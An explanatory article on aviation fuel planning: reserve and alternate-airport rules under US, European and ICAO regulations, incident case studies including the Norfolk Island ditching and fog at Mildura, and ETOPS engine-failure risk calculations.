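Before 2007, US rules required three- and four-engine aircraft to carry oxygen for a loss of pressure, but no extra fuel for the low-altitude flight that follows. Boeing studied a modern four-engine aircraft with normal fuel reserves and found that, on a 16-hour route, a major loss of pressure between about 7.25 and 12.5 hours after departure would leave it with too little fuel to reach either its origin or its destination at 10,000 feet. On a 10-hour flight, this period ran from about 4.5 to 7.5 hours after departure. In both cases, it was roughly a third of the flight.

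A simple calculation reproduces the longer gap. Suppose that flying at 10,000 feet takes 40% more fuel per mile, and that the reserves are worth 1.4 hours of normal cruising. After 7.25 hours, the aircraft has fuel for the remaining 8.75 hours plus the reserves, or 10.15 hours in all. Returning at low altitude would use all of it, since 7.25 × 1.4 is also 10.15. Beyond that point the aircraft can't get back, and it can't reach the destination at low altitude until 3.5 hours of the flight remain, when the 4.9 hours' worth of fuel on board equals 3.5 × 1.4. This ignores wind and the aircraft's falling weight, but it shows that the gap needs no unusual assumptions, because ordinary reserves are too small to cover a long flight at low altitude.

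Boeing's result concerns only the two ends of the route. A crew that lost pressure in the gap would survive if there was a suitable airport along the way, as there usually is. The FAA was worried about flights without one, where losing pressure would be catastrophic. Airlines flying these aircraft did not have to check conditions at possible diversion airports before departure, so whether a usable one was available was partly luck.

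Losses of pressure are rare. According to the FAA, most estimates are between 0.1 and 1 per million flight hours. Airbus gave a higher rate of 3.5 per million flight hours for failures of the pressurisation system alone, and counted nearly 3,000 losses of pressure from all causes since 1959. The FAA restated the Airbus rate as 3.5 per million flights, which understates the risk on a flight lasting many hours.

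At the Airbus rate, about one flight in 54,000 would lose pressure during the 5.25-hour gap on Boeing's 16-hour route, compared with about one in 1.9 million at the lowest rate. Only some of those flights would have no airport within reach.

### Was a new rule necessary?

Many operators and manufacturers of three- and four-engine aircraft argued that 35 years of experience showed such rules to be unnecessary, too expensive and of no benefit to safety. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003), the proposal that led to the rule, acknowledged that these aircraft had flown long routes without ETOPS-like requirements since the start of the jet age.

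The FAA replied that most earlier routes had stayed within a reasonable distance of adequate airports, but airlines were increasingly crossing regions with extreme weather and few large airports. Transport Canada counted 142,000 operations over the Canadian Arctic in 2004, up from 85,000 in 1999.

This answer is good because a safe record on easier routes is weak evidence about harder ones. The low rates also weaken the operators' argument. If a dangerous loss of pressure happens on fewer than one long flight in 54,000, and many of those flights have an airport nearby, decades could pass without a disaster even if the danger is real. But the FAA based its case for the fuel rule on Boeing's calculation rather than an accident, so it could not show how many lives the rule would save.

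At least the cost was small. The FAA estimated that the whole 2007 rule, which covered much more than fuel, would cost airlines and US manufacturers of aircraft with more than two engines $7.7 million over 16 years.

The resulting requirement applies to aircraft with more than two engines that fly more than 90 minutes from an adequate airport, measured at normal cruise with all engines running. If the aircraft loses cabin pressure at the most critical point, it must have enough fuel to descend to a safe altitude, reach an adequate airport in the expected weather, hold for 15 minutes and land. The eCFR text does not add the 5% margins for wind and deterioration to this requirement. On ETOPS flights, the full critical fuel scenario applies instead.

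Several airlines objected that the 15 minutes of holding would raise their costs. The FAA answered that the ordinary rules already required 30 minutes, so the same fuel could serve both purposes. Others asked why the threshold was 90 minutes. The agency had taken it from the older rule on losing two engines, which suggests that it chose the number for consistency rather than calculating it from the fuel needed after a loss of pressure.

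## When must a flight have a second destination, and how much reserve fuel?

Most flights stay close enough to an airport that they don't need extra fuel for a mid-route diversion, but every airline flight needs a plan for trouble at the destination, such as fog or an aircraft stuck on the runway. The plan usually names a destination alternate, and it always includes fuel that the crew do not expect to burn.

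### What each part of the fuel load is for

European guidance in EASA's *AMC and GM to Part-CAT* (2022) divides the fuel load into eight items.

| Item | What it pays for | Uncertainty it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Engines and auxiliary power before take-off | Little, since planners use known local conditions |
| Trip | Flight to the destination by the expected route, with an approach and landing | None, since this is the forecast itself |
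| Contingency | Burning more than the forecast | Wrong wind forecasts, worse altitudes, longer routings, unexpected delays |
| Destination alternate | A missed approach, the flight to the alternate and a landing there | The destination turns out to be unusable |
| Final reserve | 30 minutes of holding for a jet | Whatever is left after everything else has gone wrong |
| Additional | Reaching an airport from the worst point of the route | Engine failure or loss of cabin pressure |
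| Extra | Delays and restrictions known before departure | None, since the planner can predict them |
| Discretionary | Anything the captain wants it for | The captain's own doubts about the plan |

Contingency fuel is only for problems the planner could not foresee. If an airport has announced runway maintenance that will slow arrivals, the planner must load extra fuel for the delay. Using contingency fuel instead would leave none for unexpected delays.

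The captain alone decides on discretionary fuel, and under the guidance nobody may encourage or discourage the choice. Carrying extra fuel costs money because a heavier aircraft burns more, so an airline has a reason to pressure captains who regularly ask for more fuel than planned.

Crews may use the contingency and alternate fuel during the flight, but they should still have the final reserve in the tanks when they land.

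American rules divide fuel into fewer categories. The eCFR text sets amounts for the trip, the alternate and the reserve, and requires the planner to consider forecast weather, expected traffic delays, a possible missed approach at the destination and anything else that might delay the landing.

### How much fuel the rules require

ICAO's worldwide standards use the same basic fuel amounts as the European scheme. The United States has one rule for domestic flights and another for jets flying internationally.

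| | US domestic | US international | ICAO and European basic scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contingency | No set amount | 10% of the flight time | 5% of trip fuel, or 5 minutes' holding if that is more |
| Alternate | Fuel to the most distant alternate listed | Fuel to the most distant alternate listed | Fuel to the alternate that needs the most |
| Final reserve | 45 minutes at cruise consumption | 30 minutes' holding at 1,500 feet | 30 minutes' holding at 1,500 feet |

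The illustrative aircraft from the previous section burns 4,800 kg an hour in cruise and 4,000 kg an hour in a holding pattern. In this example, it flies for five hours to a destination whose alternate is about half an hour away.

| Item | US domestic | US international | European basic scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 300 kg | 300 kg | 300 kg |
| Trip | 24,000 kg | 24,000 kg | 24,000 kg |
| Contingency | 0 kg | 2,400 kg | 1,200 kg |
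| Alternate | 2,600 kg | 2,600 kg | 2,600 kg |
| Final reserve | 3,600 kg | 2,000 kg | 2,000 kg |
| **Total** | **30,500 kg** | **31,300 kg** | **30,100 kg** |

The totals are within 4% of each other, but they diverge on longer flights because the American domestic reserve is fixed, while the international rule's 10% allowance grows with flight time. For this aircraft, the international rule requires more fuel than the domestic one on any flight longer than 3 hours 20 minutes. On a 12-hour flight, it requires 72 minutes of contingency fuel, twice the European amount.

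The FAA can authorise an airline to carry less fuel than the standard international amount, and can demand more on a particular route if safety requires it. None of the figures seems to come from a calculation of how often flights run short. EASA's *NPA 2016-06 (A)* (2016), the proposal that led to the current European rules, noted that many requirements for fuel and alternates had not changed since the 1950s.

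### When a flight can go without an alternate

A flight may leave without a destination alternate if the weather at its destination is forecast to be good enough from one hour before its expected arrival to one hour after.

| | US domestic | US international | European basic scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest flight | No limit | 6 hours | 6 hours, or 4 hours remaining if the crew replan in flight |
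| Cloud ceiling | 2,000 ft | 2,000 ft, or 1,500 ft above the lowest approach minimum if that is higher | 2,000 ft, or 500 ft above the circling height if that is higher |
| Visibility | 3 miles (4.8 km) | 3 miles, or 2 miles above the approach minimum if that is more | 5 km |
| Runways | No requirement | No requirement | Two separate usable runways |

Some international destinations require a circling approach, in which the crew descend below the cloud and then fly round to a different runway. For these, American rules require an alternate airport unless the cloud ceiling is at least 1,500 feet above the circling minimum.

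The time limit makes sense because forecasts are less accurate further ahead. ICAO's targets, as EASA gives them, are for cloud height to be within 30% of an ordinary airport forecast in 70% of cases, and within 30% of a two-hour landing forecast in 90%. If the forecast ceiling was 2,000 feet and the actual one was 30% lower, it would be 1,400 feet, far above the few hundred feet that most approaches need. The test therefore allows for ordinary forecast errors, but not for fog that the forecaster didn't expect.

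The runway requirement is there because a broken aircraft can block an airport's only runway even in perfect weather. European planning rules aim to keep two safe landing options open until the flight reaches its destination. Two runways at one airport can count as both options if no single accident or change in the weather could close them together. The American tests cover only the weather, so a domestic flight to a single-runway airport on a clear day can leave with no alternate and a 45-minute reserve.

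American domestic rules require a second alternate when the forecasts for the destination and the first alternate are both marginal. European rules require two alternates if the destination doesn't meet the weather test or has no forecast. A European flight can therefore leave for an airport where the forecast weather is below the landing minimum, as long as two other airports are expected to be open. The general American rule forbids dispatch to such an airport.

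The alternate needs its own weather margin. In the basic European scheme, this is the same 200 or 400 feet of cloud height that European ETOPS alternates have needed. Under American rules, a flight already in the air may continue to its destination only if an alternate on its release is still forecast to meet the full alternate minimums. This is stricter than the recheck for ETOPS alternates, which requires only the ordinary landing minimum. However, the dispatcher can amend the release to name any other qualifying alternate within the aircraft's fuel range.

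If the crew plan to use satellite navigation, European guidance also requires either the destination or the alternate to have an instrument approach that works without it. Otherwise a jammed satellite signal could make both airports unusable in cloud, however far apart they are.

### Isolated airports

Some islands have no second airport within a sensible distance. For an approved route without an alternate, the American rule requires enough fuel to reach the destination and then fly for two more hours at normal cruise consumption. The European rule also requires two hours of fuel, but that includes the final reserve, so the crew has about 90 minutes to wait for a shower to pass or for someone to clear the runway.

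Under the European scheme, an airport counts as isolated if the fuel needed to reach the nearest alternate, plus the final reserve, is more than those two hours' worth. For the example aircraft, two hours' fuel is 9,600 kg and the final reserve is 2,000 kg, so an island is isolated if the diversion would burn more than 7,600 kg, or about 95 minutes of cruising. A five-hour flight to an isolated island would need 35,100 kg under the European rules, 5,000 kg more than the same flight with an alternate half an hour away.

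Each of these flights has a point of no return, the last place from which it can still reach another airport with its reserves intact. If the only other airport is the one it left, the point comes at:

time after take-off = E × R ÷ (R + O)

E is the number of hours the aircraft can fly without using its reserves, O is its ground speed flying out and R is its ground speed flying back. The example aircraft takes off with 34,800 kg of fuel. After 1,200 kg of contingency fuel and 2,000 kg of final reserve are set aside, it has enough to fly for about 6 hours 35 minutes. In still air, it reaches the point of no return halfway through that time, 3 hours 17 minutes after take-off. For the remaining 1 hour 43 minutes of the flight, it has only one place to land.

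The point of no return depends on how much fuel is on board, unlike an equal-time point. Under ICAO's standards, a flight to an isolated airport may pass this point only if the latest weather, traffic and other conditions indicate that the aircraft will be able to land. The aircraft must also have enough fuel left for the rest of the trip, contingencies and the two-hour reserve.

### The ditching off Norfolk Island

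In November 2009 a small jet on an air ambulance flight from Samoa reached Norfolk Island, in the Pacific east of Australia, when the cloud was low, and it didn't have enough fuel to fly anywhere else. The crew tried four approaches in the dark and then ditched in the sea. All six people on board survived, after 85 minutes in the water with three life jackets and no raft. Rescuers were searching in the wrong area until a firefighter happened to see the captain's torch.

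The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's 2017 final report, *Fuel planning event, weather-related event and ditching*, found that the forecast at the planning stage was above the alternate minimums, so the rules for this kind of flight did not require fuel for an alternate or for holding. The captain left with about 7,200 lb of fuel, though the operator's pilots consistently took about 8,700 lb on such trips. Even without an alternate, the smaller load did not meet the requirement to allow for aircraft system failures.

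The weather got worse during the flight. The point of no return should have been the safeguard, but the captain did not use an appropriate method to calculate it, and the crew did not ask for enough information before passing it. Air traffic services in Fiji and New Zealand also failed to pass on everything they should have, so the crew decided to continue with incomplete weather information.

The ATSB blamed the system around the captain as well as the captain. The operator had no explicit fuel rules for remote islands and no second pilot checking the captain's fuel calculations, and relied on its pilots' cautious habits. Australian law classed air ambulance flights as "aerial work", which had weaker fuel requirements than charter flights carrying passengers to the same island. In 2014 the Australian regulator began requiring every passenger-carrying transport flight to the country's remote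 islands, including air ambulances, to leave with fuel for an alternate, even when the forecast was good.

### Earning a smaller reserve in Europe

A fixed percentage doesn't account for how well an airline predicts its own fuel consumption. According to Bristol Groundschool's *New EASA Fuel Policy Effective 30th October 2022*, European rules that took effect on that date let an airline follow the basic scheme, adopt approved variations on it, or design an individual scheme. EASA expected that letting better-managed airlines carry less fuel would reduce costs and emissions.

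To use a variation on contingency fuel, an airline must monitor each aircraft's fuel consumption, because two aircraft of the same type can burn noticeably different amounts. It can then choose among several methods, and all but one must provide at least five minutes' holding fuel.

The simplest option cuts the allowance from 5% of trip fuel to 3% if there is a suitable airport near the later part of the route. On a 2,400-mile flight, this airport must lie within 480 miles of a point 600 miles before the destination. A crew burning too much fuel can land there and refuel. In the five-hour example, the change reduces the fuel the flight must carry by 480 kg.

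Another option is a flat 20 minutes' worth of trip fuel. That is less than 5% of the trip fuel only on flights longer than 6 hours 40 minutes, so it mainly helps long-haul airlines.

An airline can also plan to decide partway through the flight whether to stop for fuel. It names a nearer airport as a possible refuelling stop and picks a decision point along the route. Contingency fuel for the real destination then has to cover only the stretch after that point. If the decision point is four hours into the example flight, the contingency fuel is 5% of the last hour's fuel, or 240 kg. This is the only method without the five-minute minimum, which would be 333 kg for this aircraft. The aircraft must still carry enough fuel to reach the refuelling stop with full reserves, which can reduce the saving.

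### The statistical method

The most data-driven variation sets contingency fuel from the airline's own record instead of the percentage. For at least two years, the airline compares planned and actual trip fuel for one aircraft type between one pair of cities. It then loads enough contingency fuel to have covered a chosen share of those flights.

| Situation | Example of acceptable coverage |
|---|---|
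| Flight under 2 hours, or no suitable en-route airport | 99% of past flights, plus 3% of trip fuel |
| Flight over 2 hours with a suitable en-route airport | 99% |
| The same, with two separate runways and good weather at the destination | 90% |

Suppose an airline flies the five-hour route once a day. After two years it has flown about 730 flights, which it ranks by how much more fuel each burned than planned. The 99% level is roughly the eighth-worst flight. If that flight used 800 kg more than planned, the airline can load 800 kg instead of 1,200 kg. The 90% level is about the 73rd-worst flight, where the excess might be only 450 kg.

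At 90% coverage, one flight in ten would use all its contingency fuel. Those flights would still have the final reserve and any alternate fuel, and this lower coverage applies only where the destination has two runways and good weather.

The 99% figure is based on very little data, since about seven flights in two years lie beyond it. One unusual winter could shift it a lot. The method also works best for errors that repeat, such as a route that air traffic control regularly lengthens. It doesn't account for a storm worse than any in the past two years, which is a good reason to leave the final reserve out of the calculation.

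### Individual schemes

An airline with an individual scheme can depart further from the standard amounts, but it has to prove more. Under EASA's guidance, it first spends at least two years tracking safety indicators, agreed with the regulator, under its current scheme. These include how often flights use all their contingency fuel, divert, declare low fuel or land with less than the final reserve. The airline must also identify the new hazards and show that safety will be at least as good as before.

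The airline also needs the means to notice trouble during a flight, including computerised flight planning based on data from each aircraft, continuous monitoring of weather and airports, and two independent ways of communicating with the crew. After approval, the airline keeps measuring its indicators. If one gets worse, the airline must find the cause and fix it, and it must tell the regulator if it misses a target. The regulator may suspend the approval for only the affected fleet or region.

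Airlines with good monitoring can also get smaller weather margins. For a precision approach, the extra visibility required at an alternate can fall from 800 to 550 metres on flights of up to six hours. It can fall to 300 metres, with 100 feet of extra cloud height, if the airline also has approval for low-visibility approaches and the alternate has usable precision approaches to two separate runways.

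This approach is weak because the worst outcomes are rare. EASA suggests checking that the average number of landings below the final reserve does not rise. If an airline had two such landings in the two years before the change and three in the two years after, nobody could tell whether the new scheme was less safe or the airline was unlucky. More frequent events, such as flights that use 85% of their contingency fuel, reveal a change sooner and more reliably. But they are only a proxy, since a scheme could do well on ordinary days and badly in a storm.

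### "Minimum fuel" and "mayday fuel"

Under every scheme, European crews check their fuel at least once an hour. If they expect to arrive with less than the alternate fuel plus the final reserve, the captain should ask air traffic control about delays and decide whether to continue or divert.

A crew declare "minimum fuel" when they have committed to one airport and any further delay could make them land with less than the final reserve. This is not yet an emergency, and the crew should not expect priority over other flights. Controllers should tell them about any new delay and pass the declaration on to the next controller.

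If the crew calculate that they can no longer land without using some of the final reserve, they declare a fuel emergency by saying "mayday" three times, then "fuel". They may then consider any runway, including a military or closed one, and break normal rules where safety requires it.

In one of EASA's examples, an aircraft arrives with 62 minutes of fuel, made up of 7 minutes of contingency fuel, 25 for the alternate and 30 of final reserve. Controllers tell the crew to expect a 25-minute wait. After seven minutes, holding uses fuel they would need to reach the alternate. If the weather is good, they may choose to stay, and they declare minimum fuel once they can no longer divert. They should start their approach with about 37 minutes of fuel left, so they would have to declare a mayday if they were delayed by more than about seven more minutes.

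The rules allow the crew in that example to give up the alternate in exchange for a longer wait at an airport they have good reason to trust. An alternate in the flight plan may therefore be out of reach by the time the crew need it.

### Fog at Mildura

On 18 June 2013, two Boeing 737s, one from Virgin Australia and one from Qantas, were approaching Adelaide, where the weather had not improved as forecast. ATSB's *Landing below minima involving Boeing 737s, VH-YIR and VH-VYK* (2016) describes how both diverted to Mildura and found fog there.

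Mildura is about 220 nautical miles from Adelaide, and its reported and forecast weather had been much better. Neither crew had enough fuel to go anywhere else. The Qantas aircraft had less fuel left, so the Virgin crew let it go first. It landed after descending 240 feet below the minimum altitude to find the runway, according to *B737, Mildura VIC Australia, 2013*. The Virgin crew went 260 feet below the minimum on their first approach and saw nothing. They landed on the second, with cloud reported at 100 feet and visibility of 200 metres, according to *B738, Mildura VIC Australia, 2013*.

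Both crews had an alternate and used it as intended. The planning margins could not have protected them against a change from good weather to thick fog, because such margins are meant to cover what EASA calls "minor unforeseen weather deteriorations". A bigger margin probably wouldn't have helped, because the forecast would still have met it. More fuel would have let the crews wait or fly to a third airport.

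The case also suggests that the forecasts for the two airports are not independent, because fog and low cloud can form across a whole region on the same calm winter night. If each forecast were badly wrong on one morning in 50 and the errors were independent, both would be wrong on one morning in 2,500. With shared weather, both are probably wrong more often than that. Both aircraft were also sent to the same alternate, so one bad forecast affected them both.

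### Storms, queues and refused diversions

On 3 October 2025 a Boeing 737-800 flying from Pisa to Glasgow Prestwick for Ryanair ran into Storm Amy. It abandoned two approaches at Prestwick and one at Edinburgh, then landed at Manchester with 363 kg of fuel left. According to UK Aviation News' *Boeing 737 lands at Manchester with just 363kg of fuel* (2026), the British Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) found that the crew met windshear, a sudden change in wind speed or direction, three times, and that an initial refusal of their request to divert contributed to the incident. None of the 177 people on board were hurt.

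The planned final reserve was 1,101 kg, according to the AAIB's final report of September 2026, as reported in Williams's *Three landing attempts in the storm, then the mayday* (2026). If that was enough for 30 minutes, the 363 kg left at landing would have lasted just under ten, close to the nine minutes reported in Sky TG24's *Aereo Ryanair atterra a Manchester con 9 minuti di carburante residuo* (2026). The crew had loaded extra fuel because of the storm, but the three failed approaches used it up. The final reserve prevented a crash, but two-thirds of it was gone by landing, and the rest was probably too little for another missed approach.

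Unlike the fog at Mildura, this storm was expected. The crew had planned for the wind but still ran short of fuel because the same weather covered the nearby airports that would normally have been the quickest to reach. In such conditions, choosing a nearby alternate reduces the planned fuel but offers less protection than choosing a distant one outside the storm.

An earlier British case shows that an alternate can be unavailable even when its weather is acceptable. In December 2023 a Boeing 787 from Cancún was holding near Manchester in high winds when the captain decided to divert to East Midlands, the planned alternate. The AAIB reports that East Midlands refused the flight because it had no capacity. The crew went to Birmingham instead, met windshear on the approach and had to go around. They declared a fuel emergency and landed on the second attempt with less than the final reserve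 remaining. Because of the forecast, they had loaded 984 kg of additional fuel, enough for about 15 minutes at the example aircraft's holding rate.

Planners approve flights one at a time, and each flight can name the same alternate. Suppose twelve aircraft bound for Manchester all list East Midlands, which can take four at short notice. Every plan passes the weather and fuel tests, but if Manchester closes, East Midlands won't have room for eight of the aircraft. American planners must allow for expected traffic delays, and European captains must consider traffic at the alternate before diverting, but neither requirement reserves a space on the ground.

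## How is the maximum diversion time worked out?

The planners in these examples start from a limit that the regulator has already set, such as 120 or 180 minutes. For twin-engine aircraft, regulators derived that limit from the chance that, after one engine failed, the other would fail before the aircraft could land. Modern engines are reliable enough for this calculation to allow very long diversions. Equipment that protects the aircraft for only a few hours, such as cargo fire suppression, now usually limits the time.

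### The chance of losing both engines

The calculation begins with the in-flight shutdown rate, which is the number of engine shutdowns in the air per 1,000 engine-hours. A twin-engine plane accumulates two engine-hours in every hour of flight. For 180-minute diversions, the FAA has long used a target rate of 0.02, or one shutdown per 50,000 engine-hours.

Suppose a flight lasts T = 8 hours and its longest diversion to an airport on one engine would take D = 3 hours. Let r = 0.00002 be the chance that an engine shuts down in any one hour.

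1. Either engine could fail first, at any point in the flight, so the chance of losing one is 2 × r × T. That is 0.00032, or about one flight in 3,100.
2. The other engine must then keep running for up to D hours. The chance that it fails in that time is r × D, which is 0.00006, or about one in 17,000.
3. Multiplying the two gives the chance of losing both engines on one flight:

2 × r² × T × D

The chance for this flight is 1.9 in 100 million, or one in 52 million. Defense Daily quotes the same figure from Pierre Sprey, whom it calls a statistical expert, for the same shutdown rate and a three-hour diversion. Defense Daily gives the figure per hour of engine operation, but the arithmetic fits a whole eight-hour flight. If airlines made 1,000 such flights a day, roughly the worldwide number of ETOPS flights in 2004, they could expect to lose both engines this way about once in 140 years.

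### What the formula assumes

| Assumption | What happens in practice | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The shutdown rate is the same throughout the flight | It is higher in the climb and lower in cruise | Too high for a first failure in cruise |
| The second engine is no more likely to fail when it works alone | It runs at higher power | Too low |
| Every diversion takes the full D hours | Most start closer to an airport | Too high |
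| An engine that shuts down stays off | Crews can restart some | Too high |
| Losing both engines means losing the aircraft | A few crews have glided to a safe landing | Slightly too high |
| The two failures have nothing to do with each other | One cause can stop both engines | Too low, perhaps by a lot |

The multiplication also needs r × T to be small, and here it is only 0.00016.

The most doubtful of these assumptions is that engine failures are independent. The National Research Council's *Probability and Reliability Analysis* (1998) uses a twin-engine aircraft to show that assuming independence understates the risk. The other assumptions matter less, partly because some of their errors cancel out.

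MathPages' *Dual Failures with General Densities* corrects for the length of the diversion with a piece of geometry. Draw a square whose sides are each T hours long, and mark the time at which one engine fails along the bottom and the other up the side. Every point in the square is then a possible pair of failures. The aircraft is lost only if the point falls in a band along the diagonal, where the failures come too close together for the crew to land in between. The band narrows at both ends because an aircraft that has just taken off can turn back, and one that is nearly at its destination can carry on. The area of the band is 2 × D × (T − D), so the chance becomes:

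2 × r² × D × (T − D)

This gives 1.2 in 100 million for the example flight, so the simple version is 60% too high. The corrected formula holds only if D is no more than half of T. MathPages also allows for a slower speed on one engine. If the aircraft flies at 400 knots on one engine and 480 on two, the answer rises to 1.3 in 100 million.

EASA's *Extended Range Operation with Two-Engine Aeroplanes ETOPS Certification and Operation* (2010) draws on ten years of manufacturers' data for large engines. It takes the shutdown rate in cruise as half the overall rate, and the rate for an engine working alone at maximum continuous power as twice the overall rate. These two adjustments for engine power cancel when the rates are multiplied, so the European formula for the risk per flight hour is the geometric formula divided by T.

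Boeing thinks such estimates are too pessimistic. Boeing's *ETOPS IFSD risk calculator*, a patent for software that calculates the risk separately for each phase of a flight, says about a dozen equations underlie current regulations. It says most rules don't quote them because people understand they are only approximate. In the three years to June 2008, 5 of the 23 cruise shutdowns in the patent's data involved engines the crew could have restarted. Some shutdowns come from false warnings, and a crew with only one engine left would keep it running despite a doubtful oil-filter light.

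Boeing doubles the cruise rate for the second engine and calls that very conservative, but EASA's figures are four times the cruise rate. Using Boeing's multiplier and its restart figure would cut EASA's estimate to about two-fifths of its current value. Boeing has an interest in longer diversions because it sells twin-engine aircraft, and the patent's stated purpose includes encouraging regulators to allow them. Its point about restarts is reasonable, but 23 shutdowns are a small sample.

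An error in the estimated shutdown rate matters more than most of these refinements because the formula squares the rate. If the true rate is 50% higher than the estimate, the risk is 125% higher than calculated.

### The FAA's exposure index

Until the 2000s, regulators controlled this risk by setting a maximum engine shutdown rate and a maximum distance from an airport. In its 2003 proposal, the FAA called this a one-dimensional model. The model treats the risk as constant along the route, although the distance to the nearest alternate airport changes. It also leaves out the extra risk of a longer flight and can't be used to work out how much farther an aircraft with better engines could safely go.

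The FAA proposed a two-dimensional measure instead, the ETOPS exposure index:

index = route length × average diversion distance × shutdown rate²

Distances are in nautical miles and the rate is per 1,000 engine-hours. The FAA calls the product of the first two terms the route's footprint. The index is essentially the formula for the probability of losing both engines, but it uses distances instead of times and leaves out the constants. It is therefore not a probability, and is useful only for comparing one operation with another.

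The FAA started from the premise that ETOPS had an excellent safety record and that any expansion should preserve it. It took a typical 180-minute operation as the benchmark and looked for other operations with the same index.

| Route length | Average diversion distance | Shutdown rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,500 miles | 800 miles | 0.02 | 1,760 |
| 5,500 miles | 3,200 miles | 0.01 | 1,760 |
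| 11,000 miles | 1,600 miles | 0.01 | 1,760 |

Halving the shutdown rate allows four times the footprint because losing the aircraft takes two failures. Each becomes half as likely, so the chance of both falls to a quarter. The airline can use the gain to fly farther from airports, fly longer routes, or do some of each.

The index can also differ between flights that meet the same distance limit. Suppose two aircraft with a shutdown rate of 0.02 are each 1,200 miles from an alternate at the farthest point. One crosses 2,400 miles of ocean between two airports, so its average distance from the nearer airport is 600 miles and its index is 576. The other is the FAA's benchmark flight, which spends much longer far from land and has three times the exposure.

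The second case in the table can't happen on a direct route. Halfway along a 5,500-mile flight, the aircraft is 2,750 miles from either end, so its distance from the nearer end averages 1,375 miles over the flight, even if there are no airports in between. The allowance for the better engines is therefore larger than the route could require. By the same arithmetic, at a rate of 0.01 an aircraft could fly about 8,400 miles with no airport along the way and still not exceed 1,760.

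The FAA used the index to evaluate the risk but did not turn it into a limit for each flight. Airlines still plan with a maximum diversion time, which is much easier for a dispatcher to apply and an inspector to check.

### The FAA's conclusion at 0.01

The advisory group that helped draft the American rule compared several versions of the risk equation. According to the FAA, each showed that with a shutdown rate of about 0.01 per 1,000 engine-hours, diversion times for twin-engine planes could be practically unrestricted. The FAA agreed that independent engine failures would be too unlikely at that rate to justify a limit, and that attention should move to other risks.

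It also argued, more intuitively, that a rate of 0.01 means about two shutdowns in the life of a typical airliner, and that two unrelated shutdowns are unlikely to fall on the same flight. This is persuasive for a single aircraft but ignores the size of the world fleet. With enough aircraft, even a very unlikely coincidence will eventually happen. The formula is more useful here because it gives a probability per flight, which can be multiplied by the number of flights. At 0.01, the eight-hour flight with a three-hour diversion has a 4.8 in a billion chance of losing both engines, so 1,000 such flights a day would produce one case in about 570 years.

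The FAA's group applied the same reasoning to larger aircraft. It assumed that an aircraft with three or four engines would be lost if three of them failed, though some crews have landed safely on one engine out of four. On that assumption, a three-engine aircraft with a shutdown rate of 0.2 is as safe as a twin with a rate of 0.01, and so is a four-engine aircraft with a rate of 0.1. The four-engine aircraft needs more reliable engines because it has more that can fail, and the model assumes it can't fly on the last one. Today's shutdown rates are so far below both figures that the FAA saw no need to set a limit as a condition of approving these aircraft.

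### The European curve

European regulators started with an absolute target. EASA takes the rate of fatal accidents from all causes in modern jets as 0.3 per million flying hours, and says ETOPS aircraft should do at least as well. It allocates one-hundredth of that rate to the loss of both engines from independent causes, which gives a target of 3 per billion flying hours for diversions of up to 180 minutes.

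The regulators used this target and a 1984 ICAO formula to derive a curve that sets a lower shutdown rate for longer diversion times. The same model appears in GCAA's *Extended Range Operation with Two Engine Aeroplanes* (2005), guidance from the aviation regulator of the United Arab Emirates. Under this guidance, the curve can in principle be continuous, but steps such as 90 or 120 minutes may be necessary for practical reasons.

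The one-hundredth share is a judgement. EASA describes it as the proportion "previously considered appropriate". Most engine-related accidents have had other causes, such as an engine breaking apart or a crew error after a failure. If regulators had allocated two hundredths instead of one, the permitted shutdown rate would have been about 40% higher.

Beyond 180 minutes, the target becomes one in a billion per flight hour, which aviation regulators call "extremely improbable". EASA tightened the target because the earlier one was based on less reliable engines than airlines now use. Keeping the earlier target would have allowed the longer flights to be less safe than the shorter ones had been in practice.

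EASA's curve for these diversions runs from about 0.014 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours at three hours to 0.01 at ten. Its sample calculation uses a 20-hour flight that loses an engine halfway, ten hours from a landing. At a rate of 0.01, the chance of losing both engines is exactly one in a billion per flight hour. Applying the formula to the same 20-hour flight with shorter diversion times gives these limits:

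| Diversion time | Highest shutdown rate that meets the target |
|---|---|
| 3 hours | 0.0140 |
| 4 hours | 0.0125 |
| 5 hours | 0.0115 |
| 7 hours | 0.0105 |
| 10 hours | 0.0100 |

The limits flatten out because a crew on a 20-hour flight can always turn back or carry on to the destination. With permission for a seven-hour diversion, only the middle six hours of the flight are more than seven hours from both ends, so extending the limit to ten hours adds little risk. At ten hours, the aircraft needs no airport along the route. The FAA reached the same conclusion. However, EASA's sample calculation ignores the slower speed on one engine. At 400 knots instead of 480, the ten hours become twelve and the risk rises to 1.2 in a billion, slightly over the target.

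### Where the two approaches differ

| | FAA | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Diversions up to 180 minutes | 0.02 for 180 minutes; about 0.05 for 120, if planned fixes will bring it down to 0.02 | A curve based on 3 in a billion per flight hour |
| Diversions beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | A curve from 0.014 to 0.01, based on one in a billion per flight hour |
| Basis | No more risk than ETOPS flights already carried | A share of the overall accident rate, then "extremely improbable" |

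An aircraft with a shutdown rate of 0.012 would meet the European target for a four-hour diversion but miss the American one. The European approach is fairer because shorter diversions carry less risk, but the American approach is easier to administer, and the difference is small when shutdown rates are below 0.01.

In EASA's *Comment Response Document (CRD) to Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2008-01* (2010), Airbus complained that the relationship between shutdown rate and diversion time was outdated and did not match the FAA's. It asked for numerical rates to replace or accompany the curves. EASA kept the curves because they avoid sudden jumps. The allowed rate still jumps at 180 minutes, where the stricter target begins to apply. For the 20-hour flight, the old target would have allowed a rate of 0.024 at that point instead of 0.014.

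The two regulators also measure different things. The FAA's index covers a whole flight, so doubling the route at the same average distance from airports doubles the index. EASA's target is per flight hour, so a longer flight may carry more total risk. Passengers probably care more about the chance of an accident on their flight, but an hourly rate is easier to compare with other accident statistics.

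### The shortest-lived system

An aircraft whose engines would justify a ten-hour diversion may carry only enough extinguishing agent to hold back a cargo fire for a few hours. The cargo holds of most passenger aircraft have an active suppression system that releases the agent from containers. The agent has to put the fire out, or at least stop it from flaring up again, until the aircraft lands.

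For diversions of up to 180 minutes, *Considering time-limited systems in planning ETOPS alternates* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) requires time-limited systems to last 15 minutes longer than the diversion, which the airline calculates at the approved one-engine speed in still air. A fire-suppression system that lasts 195 minutes can support a 180-minute diversion. If it lasts 165 minutes, the limit is 150 minutes, however reliable the engines are. The wording was the same when checked in June 2025.

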